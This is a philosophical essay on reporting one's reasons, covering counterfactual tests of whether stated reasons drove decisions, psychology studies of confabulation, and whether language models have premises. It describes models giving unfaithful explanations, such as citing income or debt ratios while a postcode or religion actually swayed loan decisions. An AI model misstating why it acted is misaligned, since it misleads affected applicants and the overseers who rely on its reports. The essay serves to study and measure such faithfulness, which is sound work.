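Anscombe imagines a man pumping poisoned water who says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job, and she asks whether someone can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. If he could, people could clear themselves of almost anything. Millgram observes that it would be socially unworkable if the man could answer an accusation of murder by announcing that he had decided his intention was to get paid. A blameless career as a water carrier would not help his defense either.

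One complication is that an action may still be under way when the agent explains it. If a friend asks Peter for his reasons when he is halfway through a long application, Peter might realise that he is ashamed of caring so much about the money and resolve to continue only for his country's sake. His answer could then be true of the second half of the application but not of the first.

A person's state of mind may also be somewhat indefinite until he describes it. Moran thinks there is some truth in the idea that how we characterise an emotion can help determine what it is, but he says we can explain this only if the person is partly deciding how to feel and not merely interpreting himself. Perhaps Peter's motives were also indefinite, and by calling them patriotic he settles what enlisting will mean to him from now on. But if there was no definite fact about which consideration moved him,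 his later account cannot correctly report one.

Schumann suggested that we can find out why Peter enlisted partly by seeing what he does later when patriotism and money conflict. McGeer's point implies that this evidence is weaker once Peter has publicly claimed to be a patriot, because he may be living up to the claim. His behavior before anyone asked him would be better evidence. This reasoning assumes that the speaker remembers what he has said and that others can hold him to it, which may not be true of a language model.

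### Avowing a reason and reporting one

Moran defines avowal for beliefs and other attitudes, but the idea extends naturally to reasons. An agent avows a reason when she offers a consideration as her ground for acting and stands by it, and reports a reason when she says what she in fact acted on. When the woman with the vacuum cleaner says "I won't have time later" while she is still cleaning, she is normally both avowing and reporting her reason.

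When circumstances change, an agent may still be able to report a reason that she can no longer avow. Suppose a woman starts vacuuming because she thinks she will be busy in the evening, and then a friend tells her that her evening plans have fallen through. She can no longer avow that reason, and she should either stop or find another. But she can still correctly report that she started vacuuming because she thought she would be busy.

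Tense makes a similar difference. It would be odd for Peter, while enlisting for the pay, to add that the pay is no reason to enlist. Ten years later, he could sensibly say, "I enlisted because the army paid well, but that was no reason to enlist," because he would be reporting a reason he no longer endorses.

An avowal can be insincere, as when someone gives a reason she does not accept. It can also be sincere and still fail to guide what she does. A gambler who says he is staying home tonight for his family's sake may mean it and still go to the casino. His mistake, like that of the shopper with the margarine, is one of performance.

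A report of one's reason is wrong if it misdescribes what happened, however firmly the speaker stands by it. She may have forgotten, misinterpreted her own thoughts, or assumed that she must have acted on the consideration that now seems best to her. Even a true report may be a lucky guess. Someone can also correctly report a reason that he would be embarrassed to avow. A man who says "I criticised her work because she got the job I wanted" does not think this justified the criticism. He may have worked out his reason only by noticing that he had praised the same work a month earlier. He still tells us more about why he acted than a colleague who criticised the work for the same reason but sincerely says he was concerned about standards.

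## How can one test whether a stated reason drove an action?

One way to test whether a consideration made a difference to a decision is to change it and see whether the decision changes. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a ruling on sex discrimination at work, the U.S. Supreme Court described the legal test for "because of" as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Judges have to imagine the change, but testers studying a loan officer or a language model can often make it and collect a new decision.

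Suppose an agent, either a person or a language model, decides 100 loan applications. It refuses 40 people, who all have low incomes and live in Eastgate, a poor district. It approves 60, who all have good incomes and live in Westgate, a rich one. Each time, it gives the applicant's income as its reason. Income fits all 100 decisions, but so does postcode. Assume for simplicity that the agent would always make the same decision if given the same application again.

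Four tests can help, and they bear differently on whether the agent had a consideration in mind, whether it caused the decision, and whether the agent took it to support the decision:

| Test | In the loan example | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Change the stated consideration | Change only the income | Cause and, in one version, taking |
| Change something the agent did not mention | Change only the postcode | Cause |
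| Alter the reasoning midway | Change the income figure in the agent's notes before it decides | Whether a thought the agent wrote down helped cause the decision |
| Compare the agent with an observer | Ask the agent and a colleague which changes would matter | How the agent knows its reasons, not what they were |

### Changing the stated consideration

Testers give the Eastgate applicants good incomes and the Westgate applicants low ones, and change nothing else. This turns 22 of the 40 refusals into approvals and 43 of the 60 approvals into refusals, so 65 of the 100 decisions flip. The agent's decisions often depend on income, so it was not just reciting a respectable reason.

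*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this test for language models. Researchers read the model's chain of thought, build a new prompt by changing whatever is described there as decisive, and check whether the new answer is what the reasoning would lead us to expect.

The test works best if the agent doesn't remember what it said, since people may act to fit a reason once they have stated it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on describing a language model's internal activity in words, makes the related point that we should check an explanation against something it cannot influence.

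A flip shows that income helped cause a decision, but not that the agent took income to support the decision. A low figure might trigger a refusal much as the signpost triggered a turn in the stranger who had never seen one. To test whether the agent took income as support, testers can leave the income low and add that a wealthy guarantor will cover any missed payments. If the agent refuses low earners because they may not repay, the guarantor should make it reconsider. Suppose this reverses 17 of the 22 refusals that a higher income reversed. In those 17, the agent seems to treat low income as a reason to refuse, since it drops the refusal when income no longer matters to repayment. In the other five, the agent may be reacting blindly to the figure, or it may think the bank requires a minimum income even with a guarantor.

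### Changing something the agent did not mention

Next, testers restore the original incomes and swap only the postcodes. The agent now approves 12 of the 40 applicants it had refused, when they have a Westgate address, and refuses 16 of the 60 it had approved, when they have an Eastgate address. It cites income for all 28 changed decisions, calling the same income "too low" in Eastgate and "modest but sufficient" in Westgate.

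*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from a real language model. Adding one sentence about a loan applicant's religion changed the model's decision, but the model didn't cite religion in either version. It treated the applicant's ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other, though the ratio was the same.

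Arcuschin and colleagues also count flips in both directions to avoid mistaking chance for influence. In the invented example, 28 people would get a loan only with a Westgate address, and none would get one only with an Eastgate address. If the split had been 14 and 14, the agent might just have been erratic.

Such results are easy to score badly. One scoring rule counts a failure only when a decision flips and the agent doesn't mention the factor that changed. The agent has 28 failures in 100 cases, so it scores 72%, even though it never mentioned the postcode when the postcode changed its decision. An agent whose decisions flipped only twice would score at least 98%, whatever reasons it gave. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports how often a model mentions the change among the cases that flipped, which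 here would be 0 out of 28.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, also count unnecessary mentions. In their example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model might instead answer that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the insertion changes the answer and omit it otherwise. The score is the correlation, across a set of questions, between whether the inserted word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

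Suppose a second loan agent also has 28 postcode flips, but mentions the postcode in 20 of them and in 10 of the other 72 cases. The correlation between flips and mentions is about 0.56. An agent that always or never mentioned the postcode would score zero, because we couldn't tell from its stated reasons when the postcode mattered.

Even 28 flips in which the agent never mentioned the postcode do not show that the postcode was a premise. The agent may have thought, "Eastgate borrowers default more often," and not said so. An Eastgate address may instead have made the same income look smaller, without the agent reasoning from the address. Or the agent may have inferred from the address that the applicant's job was insecure, in which case its premise was about the job. In the last two cases, the stated reason is closer to the truth than the flips suggest, although the applicant has the same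 cause for complaint in all three.

The edit may also change more than testers intend. For example, a Westgate address might suggest that the house would sell for more if the borrower defaults. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to look for such side effects and discarded 42% of the factors they had planned to test. They also stress that an influence they detect may be legitimate.

### When either reason would have been enough

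Changing income left 18 of the 40 refusals in place. It is tempting to conclude that the agent misstated its reason in those 18, but some of them may have been overdetermined. Testers can find out more by also changing both factors together:

| Higher income only | Westgate address only | Both changes | Refusals | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Refuse | Approve | 16 | Low income was enough, and the address made no difference. |
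| Refuse | Approve | Approve | 6 | The address was enough, and income made no difference. |
| Approve | Approve | Approve | 6 | The agent refused only because both were present. |
| Refuse | Refuse | Approve | 9 | Either was enough. |
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 3 | Something else was enough, such as missed payments. |

The agent's account is weakest in the six cases where only the address mattered. It may be entirely correct in the nine cases where either factor alone was enough, just as Peter could have enlisted for the pay even if he would have enlisted without it.

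In those nine cases, the agent might have weighed both income and address, or it might have refused based on income without ever looking at the address. We can't determine which from the table. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses a simple system with two pathways, each sufficient on its own, and recommends that when the data fit both, researchers report that instead of picking one.

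In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, which is mainly about the parts of neural networks, Mueller (2024) suggests changing several factors together, and adding a suspected cause where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. This helps but soon becomes laborious, since with ten two-valued factors there are 1,023 ways of changing one or more of them.

The table also shows why two reasonable tests can disagree about the same explanation. A removal test checks whether the decision changes without low income, and a sufficiency test checks whether low income is enough without the Eastgate address. In the nine cases where either factor was enough, low income fails the removal test and passes the sufficiency test. The results are reversed in the six cases that needed both factors. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation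 Faithfulness*, prove that common measures of these two kinds can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice between measures depends on what an explanation claims and what people need it for.

US lenders face this choice when they refuse credit, because they must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Official guidance says these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it doesn't prescribe a single method for picking them. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history who uses much of her available credit. Together these two factors raise her risk score by 4 points, though neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One common method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 points to each of the two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists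 the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either of the two omitted factors would lower her score by the full 4 points. If the lender's record of her credit use is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

### From many decisions to one

We can score the agent's explanation on all 100 applications. Taken strictly, "I go by income" predicts that every decision will flip when income changes and that none will flip when only the postcode changes. The prediction is correct for 65 of the 100 income changes and 72 of the 100 postcode changes, for a total of 137 out of 200.

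An Eastgate applicant learns little from this score about why the agent refused her. She might be one of the 16 for whom only income mattered or one of the six for whom only the address did. Smaller effects are even less informative about individuals. In the real loan study, stating a minority religion raised one model's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 applications, so it probably made no difference for most applicants.

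Testers can do better by changing her own file. If the agent's responses are partly random, they need to submit each version many times. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this with a language model that misread a short piece of code. The code picked a random number using two inputs named "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, it could return anything from 2 to 11, but the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model misstated the range in only 1 of 30. This is strong evidence that the names caused the error on that prompt.

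A loan officer shown several versions of the same file would recognise it by the second or third attempt. Testers can instead give different versions to different officers, but the results are then averages across officers. Repeated trials show what an agent tends to do with a file, so some doubt remains about what happened on the one occasion that interests the applicant.

### Altering the reasoning midway

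Changing the application doesn't show whether the agent used the reasoning it wrote down. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and a shortcut that bypasses it. A chain of thought might contain enough information for a reader to work out the answer even if the model took the shortcut. To show that the model needed its reasoning, they say, one has to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

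Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, test this with small models trained on arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 97, so that −1 counts as 96. Given 2 × 9 − 19, a model should write 18 − 19 and then 96. If testers change the 18 to 30 before the model answers, a model that works from the written step will answer 11, but one that works from the original problem will still answer 96. Without the change, both would write the same correct solution.

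In the loan example, the clearest cases for this test are the 16 refusals in which only income mattered, because the address cannot cause a refusal there in place of income. After the agent writes its notes but before it decides, testers replace the low income in the notes with a good one and leave the application unchanged. If the agent then approves 12 of the 16, the figure in the notes helped cause the decision in those 12.

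Income may still have been the agent's reason in the other four. Raising the income in the application reversed those refusals, so the agent was presumably relying on that figure and not on its notes. It may also have noticed that the two figures disagreed and trusted the application. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out another possibility: a model with several lines of reasoning, each sufficient for its answer, may give the same answer after losing a step, and so look as if its reasoning were only for show.

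Testers can change a figure on a loan officer's worksheet, or interrupt her to say that the applicant's income was misprinted, but they cannot edit her silent thoughts. The interruption gives her new evidence, so her response shows whether she treats income as a reason for her decision, but not whether she was already thinking about it.

### Comparing the agent with an observer

Suppose testers ask the agent, for each of the 100 applications, whether swapping the postcode would change its decision. They put the same question to a colleague who has read the same applications, decisions and notes. Since 28 decisions would flip, someone who always answered "no" would be right 72 times. The agent is right 85 times, so it knows something about the postcode's influence. But if the colleague is also right 85 times, the agent's success is no evidence of privileged access. Like the colleague, the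 agent could have inferred its answers from the record, or from knowing that lenders often favour rich districts.

If the agent got 93 right and the colleague 85, the agent might be drawing on something the colleague lacked. But a loan officer may also score higher because she remembers hundreds of earlier decisions that her colleague never saw, or because she is better at this kind of prediction. The comparison is fair only if the two have the same evidence and similar ability, which is hard to arrange with people.

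A tie doesn't rule out privileged access either. The agent might have inside information but use it poorly, while a colleague who lacks it makes up for that by reasoning better.

With language models, researchers can come closer to a fair comparison by training one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model, on identical data, to predict the first model's behaviour. If the first has privileged access that helps with the task, it should do better. Karvonen and colleagues found that training made models more accurate about themselves, but that other models trained on the same data did equally well. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), however, reports an advantage over outside models and attributes it partly to access to the model's internal state. Even this advantage does not establish whether the trained model can put into words anything about its internal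 state that its outputs do not otherwise reveal.

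## How accurately do people report why they chose?

Psychologists have long compared people's explanations of their choices with outsiders' guesses. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often cannot say what influenced their judgments and choices. In their view, people explain a decision by applying a theory about what would lead someone to make it, not by remembering how they reached it. They argued that these explanations are sometimes right, but only because the theory happens to fit.

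### Four identical pairs of stockings

Bortolotti based her three imagined shoppers on an experiment in this paper. Posing as consumer researchers, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position might have made a difference, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

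Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by accident, while trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They weren't sure why position mattered. Perhaps shoppers habitually look around before choosing, and so pass over what they see first.

The study is less decisive than its fame suggests. The researchers asked which pair was best, which implied that the pairs differed and may have led people to look for a difference. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some participants may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. The effect is also visible only in the group's choices. About a quarter of the participants would presumably have picked the rightmost pair even if position had made no difference, so we can't tell which individuals picked it because of its position.

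Some other evidence in the paper is harder to explain away. In an experiment Norman Maier published in 1931, people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, but most people couldn't think of this. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked around the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the swinging cord had helped them. Maier also gave some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had played any part.

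People also credit influence to things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson asked students to read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions included a description of the baby's messy crib, and 86% of the students who read it said it had made the extract more moving. Students whose version left it out reported being just as moved.

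### What observers guessed

Nisbett and Wilson's main evidence that people apply shared theories comes from comparisons with observers. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details:

- whether the file described the applicant as physically attractive
- whether it described her academic record as superb
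- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the participant expected to meet her

The participants rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was. They then said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered only general questions, such as how much more they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

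The researchers measured the actual effect of a detail by comparing average ratings with and without it. The table shows how closely the participants' reports correlated with these effects and with the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
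|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The participants were accurate only about intelligence, and the observers were just as accurate about it. The observers' guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups used the same theories. People in the same culture largely agree about what should affect a judgment of intelligence, and these shared views happened to be correct.

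In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Nisbett and Wilson suspect that people often explain their own behavior by drawing on general beliefs about why people act, rather than by introspection. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then quickly checked that no one he strongly disliked had been there.

The match between participants and observers is striking, but these correlations compare group averages for only five details. Each participant read one version of the file, so neither she nor the researchers could know how she would have rated the applicant after reading another. A woman who said that the spilled coffee made her like the applicant more might have been right about herself even if it put most people off. To check this, researchers would need many decisions from the same person.

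Nisbett and Wilson also allow that people know things about themselves that observers don't, including what they were paying attention to and what they intended. They call this knowledge of mental content, and deny only that people can observe the process by which something affects their response. The concession is large, because an agent's end and the considerations she had in mind both seem to be content. On their view, Peter could know that he had thought about both the army's pay and his country's need for soldiers, but he would have no direct way of telling which of them led him to enlist.

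### Did the stocking study test the right thing?

*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have misread the stocking study in two ways. They expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process, when its proper target is the process itself. They also confuse introspection with other ways of reaching an answer, such as reasoning about oneself or looking back on what one did.

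In Bortolotti's example of a shopper, Sylvia, the position of the stockings she chose may have made them look brighter to her. If so, she overlooked a cause of her decision process but did not misdescribe the process.

This argument seems right about position, which was probably nobody's premise. But it does not show that the reasons participants gave were correct. A shopper who cites brightness may have had it in mind before she chose, or may have thought of it only when the interviewer asked. The researchers did not record what people thought of each pair before choosing, so we can't tell from the study how many of them gave their actual premises.

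If introspection covers only a decision that is still under way, mistakes in later explanations don't show that introspection is unreliable. But people mostly give their reasons after they have chosen, so we would still need to know how far to trust those explanations.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University found a way to catch individuals giving false explanations. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and, for some pairs, asked why they had chosen it. For three pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

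Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they later said they had noticed, the total was no more than 26%. Participants did no better when the two faces looked very different. When the researchers described a similar experiment to those who had noticed nothing, 84% thought they would have spotted such a swap.

Most participants explained the choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as those for choices that nobody had tampered with. Some participants cited a feature that only the face in their hand had. For example, a man might say he chose a woman for her dark hair when he had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as that the woman was smiling, while holding a photograph of a solemn one. Many explanations were too general to match to either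 face.

Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice the swap choice blindness. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) tested it on 180 supermarket shoppers, who tasted two jams and smelled two teas. The researchers used jars with a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so they could switch the contents by turning a jar over. When shoppers tried their chosen sample again and explained why they preferred it, they were sometimes sampling the one they had rejected. They objected at once in about 14% of these cases. The total rises to about a third if we add those who later said they had noticed and those who remarked only that the sample seemed different, such as stronger or sweeter. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, no more than half of the shoppers detected the switch. Half of the shoppers knew that they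 would take home whichever product they chose, but they were no better than the others at detecting the jam switches and worse at detecting the tea switches.

Choice blindness has limits. In *Haptic choice blindness* (2013), people chose between objects by touch and detected about 22% of swaps between similar objects but 70% between more distinctive ones. But *People confabulate with high confidence* notes that researchers have also found the effect in economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgments.

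These experiments are good evidence that a confident, detailed explanation can be false. They are much weaker evidence about the original choice, because the swap comes between the choice and the explanation. A participant may have picked the blonde woman for her smile and been able to say so if given the right photograph. When the experimenter hands the participant a different one and asks why she chose it, she naturally looks for something to like in it.

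If a prankster has switched shopping bags with me and I look in the bag to say what I bought, I will answer wrongly, but that doesn't show that I am usually wrong about my shopping. Johansson and colleagues mention the radical view that ordinary explanations may be confabulations too, since they sound like the ones people gave after experimenters secretly swapped what they had chosen. But people may find their reasons the same way in both cases, and that way may work well when nobody interferes.

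This defence of ordinary explanations does little to support the view that people have privileged access to their reasons, because if they find their reasons by looking at what they chose, an onlooker could do the same. But the participants whose reasons fitted only the original face do seem to have remembered something about their choice.

### Reporting how much each attribute mattered

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by collecting many choices from each person. Their five studies had 1,144 participants, of whom 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers.

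In two of the studies, people made 100 choices, each between two imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. In another study, people chose between real films, described by attributes such as plot and dialogue, and had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a scale from not at all to completely.

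The researchers compared these ratings with weights that they worked out from the choices. In the standard model of such decisions, a person gives an option the value

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

and tends to choose the option with the higher value. Each *x* says how the option scores on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight the person gives that attribute, from −1 to 1. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else 0. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen has a value of 0.695. One that scores 0.3 and 0.9 has a value of 0.405, so she takes the larger home. The researchers worked in the other direction, looking for the weights that best fitted each person's 100 choices.

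People often take shortcuts when they choose, and the researchers allowed for three. Someone might decide on a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute she cares about, or note which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Only 40% of participants took none of these shortcuts. Earlier studies assumed that everyone used the full method, which probably made people look less self-aware than they are.

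| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's three most heavily weighted attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who correctly reported which shortcuts they had used | 35% | 36% | 47% |

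The second row matters because about half of the people choosing homes based their choice on a single attribute and could get a perfect score just by naming it. The third row shows that people were reporting more than which attributes they had ignored. They described their shortcuts less accurately, though random guesses would have been right only about one time in six.

Individuals' accuracy in reporting why they chose ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured, including how introspective people considered themselves, predicted who would be accurate.

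### Observers and experts

Since most renters presumably like space and dislike traffic, a stranger could get many of the weights roughly right. Morris and colleagues therefore paired each observer with someone who had already chosen. Each observer saw all of that person's choices, estimated the weights and earned a bonus for accuracy. The choosers got no such bonus.

The observers still did worse. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers'. The choosers were also 24–35% more likely to report the shortcuts correctly.

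Experts had not expected people to know themselves so well. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted a correlation of 0.80, and nobody predicted a higher one. Senior faculty were the furthest off, predicting 0.32 on average. The experts did much better on the shortcuts, predicting that 36% of people would report them correctly.

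These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people only apply shared theories when they explain their choices. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain themselves accurately when the real influence was noticeable and plausible and there were few other plausible influences. Most renters who based their decision on one attribute named it correctly, even though they had also seen eight others, most of which were plausible reasons.

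But these findings don't prove that people observed their own decision-making. A woman who has always hated traffic noise could report giving traffic a heavy weight without remembering any of her choices. She would be using extra information about herself, not privileged access. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging.

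This evidence is only partly reassuring, since someone can know that she hates noise without having rented many homes. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson suggested a more direct check, asking people for their weights *before* they see the options. If the renter's forecast were as accurate as her later report, we would have no reason to think that she learned her weights by introspecting while she chose. Morris and colleagues asked people for their weights only after they had chosen.

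### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies looked at different sorts of influence. The size of a home is a reason to rent it, whereas the position of a pair of stockings is not a reason to buy it. People asked why they chose something look for reasons of this kind, so they are likely to miss other causes. The participants who reported their weights so well may have missed such causes too. For example, a row's position in the table might have swayed them, but the researchers shuffled the rows and did not ask about the influence of position. Morris and colleagues propose testing whether people can report the influence of subtle visual cues, which other researchers have found to affect choices of this kind.

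This can't be the whole explanation, because an applicant's academic record is a good reason for a rating, and the women who read her file were still mostly wrong about what had affected their ratings.

How people chose probably also matters. Those choosing homes saw each attribute by name and had to wait seven seconds before answering. The researchers had told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. Over 100 choices, someone can settle on a rule, such as taking the home with less traffic, and then remember it. The women with the file formed a few impressions of one applicant from a long document. Some of the people judging faces had only two seconds to look, and nobody gave them a list of features to compare. People can also find it hard to say what they like about a face or a jam. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that real choices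 seldom come in tables, and that people may be less aware of what influences them when nobody has spelled out the attributes.

The questions differed as well. The renters only had to say how much they had cared about each of nine listed attributes. The women with the file had to say how each detail had changed their ratings, which meant estimating how they would have rated the applicant without it. The people in the choice blindness experiments had to explain a choice they had not made, and could not give a true answer unless they noticed the swap.

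### A weight is not a premise

A person who accurately reports her weights has described a pattern in 100 choices, but has not yet said why she made any one of them. Suppose a renter gives quiet a weight of 0.5 and gives size and the kitchen 0.3 each, and compares two otherwise identical homes. The first scores 0.4 higher for quiet, which adds 0.20 to its value. The second scores 0.5 higher for both size and kitchen, which adds 0.30, so she takes the second even though she gives quiet the most weight.

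If she explains this choice by saying that quiet matters most to her, she reports her weights correctly but gives the wrong reason, because quiet counted against the home she took. Her premises were presumably that it was bigger and had a better kitchen. Her weights were not among her premises, since she reasoned from facts about the homes and not from the fact that she gives size a weight of 0.3.

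Even when a heavily weighted attribute favours the home she chose, it may not have been her premise for that choice. The model fits a single set of weights to all her choices. If she was tired by the eightieth pair and looked only at the kitchens, those weights would barely change. They also measure how strongly an attribute influenced her choices, not whether she considered it a reason for them.

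She might also be right about a single choice and wrong about her weights. A minute after choosing the second home, she may clearly remember that she wanted the bigger kitchen but have little idea how often kitchens decided her choices over the whole session. Nisbett and Wilson point out that the reverse can happen with stockbrokers, who learn in training how much weight to give a company's earnings or growth prospects. A broker could state those weights accurately before looking at any company, but to say why he recommended a particular share last Tuesday, he would have to remember that decision or work it out from the file.

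## Do AI systems have premises of their own?

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to get her to Leeds before noon on Friday. The assistant is a language model that can search timetables and buy tickets. It writes, "The 9:15 arrives at 11:40, so I'll book that one," and buys the ticket. If a human secretary had written this, we would take the arrival time to be one of the secretary's premises. But a novelist could write the same sentence for a character without anyone having reasoned about trains.

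To have reasoned practically, the assistant would need an end, such as getting the woman to Leeds on time, and an internal state that represents the arrival time and helps cause the booking in the right way. It would also have to take the arrival time to support the booking, at least in the sense that it would reconsider if it learned the train was running late. Philosophers disagree about whether language models can meet these conditions.

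### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that reasons do not guide what language models write. He mainly concludes that models are not morally responsible for anything. He says responsibility requires an agent that can take its actions as its own and whose thoughts mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet thinks that when a model writes about trains, the text is likewise about trains only because people read it that way.

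Keshet also argues that the way models produce text involves no choice. A model usually samples each word at random, weighted by probability, so the same request can get different answers. This randomness makes the output harder to predict without making it anyone's decision. He extends the argument to reasoning models, which may write several solutions and keep the most common one. In his view, they select by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, without recognising anything as a reason.

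Keshet is right that a random pick is not a choice, but the process that sets the probabilities might still respond to reasons. Suppose the assistant gives the 9:15 a probability of 99.9%, and would give the 8:50 the same probability if the 9:15 arrived after noon. Then the result depends heavily on the arrival time and hardly at all on the random pick. Developers can also remove the randomness by having the model always take the most likely word.

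Keshet's stronger claim is that statistical correlations govern everything a model writes, and he supports it partly by pointing out that developers train models to predict the next word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this kind of argument the redescription fallacy. The argument ignores the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it treats the goal of training as a full description of what the trained system does. The same mistake would lead someone to conclude that people only ever try to leave descendants, because natural selection shaped their brains.

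Moral responsibility also seems to require more than acting for a reason. A three-year-old who drags a chair to the counter to reach the biscuits is presumably acting on the premise that the chair will make her tall enough, but few people would hold her morally responsible. So even if Keshet is right about responsibility, a model might still have premises.

### Taking back a claim

Keshet also says that models do not treat their own claims as binding. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises, then defend breaking them in another conversation. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for a similar failure within one conversation, using the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion. According to Brandom, a speaker who asserts something commits herself to it. She can lose her entitlement to the claim if it conflicts with something else she accepts,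 and she must then withdraw or repair it.

In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The response favored regulation over a ban. Its stated reasons were that adults should be free to choose their relationships and that AI companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort", though it also listed risks such as dependency.

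Muhammad then asked the model to reconsider in terms such as "manipulative targeting". It responded that these concerns were serious but called for stricter regulation. It did not revise its point about free choice, although manipulation makes choices less free.

Finally, Muhammad told the model to suppose that long-term studies had shown that AI companions worsen mental health and increase social withdrawal. The model agreed that this would contradict the benefits it had claimed and make a ban easier to defend. But it kept writing "if the data showed" and never said that its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described what a revision would involve without clearly making one.

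Muhammad acknowledges that many people would hedge in the same way. The reply is that other people can remind a human speaker of what she said and hold her to it, whereas it is mostly the reader who connects a model's answers into a continuing point of view.

This is one short exchange with one model, and it seems less damaging than Muhammad suggests. Muhammad had only stipulated the studies, so a conditional answer was reasonable. Comfort can also be both genuine and harmful, as it is for some people who drink. The model became more open to a ban when Muhammad undermined one of its grounds for opposing the ban, which is the kind of response the modest taking condition requires. A more revealing test would be to have a model draft a law after hearing about the studies and check whether the draft still relied on the claim about comfort.

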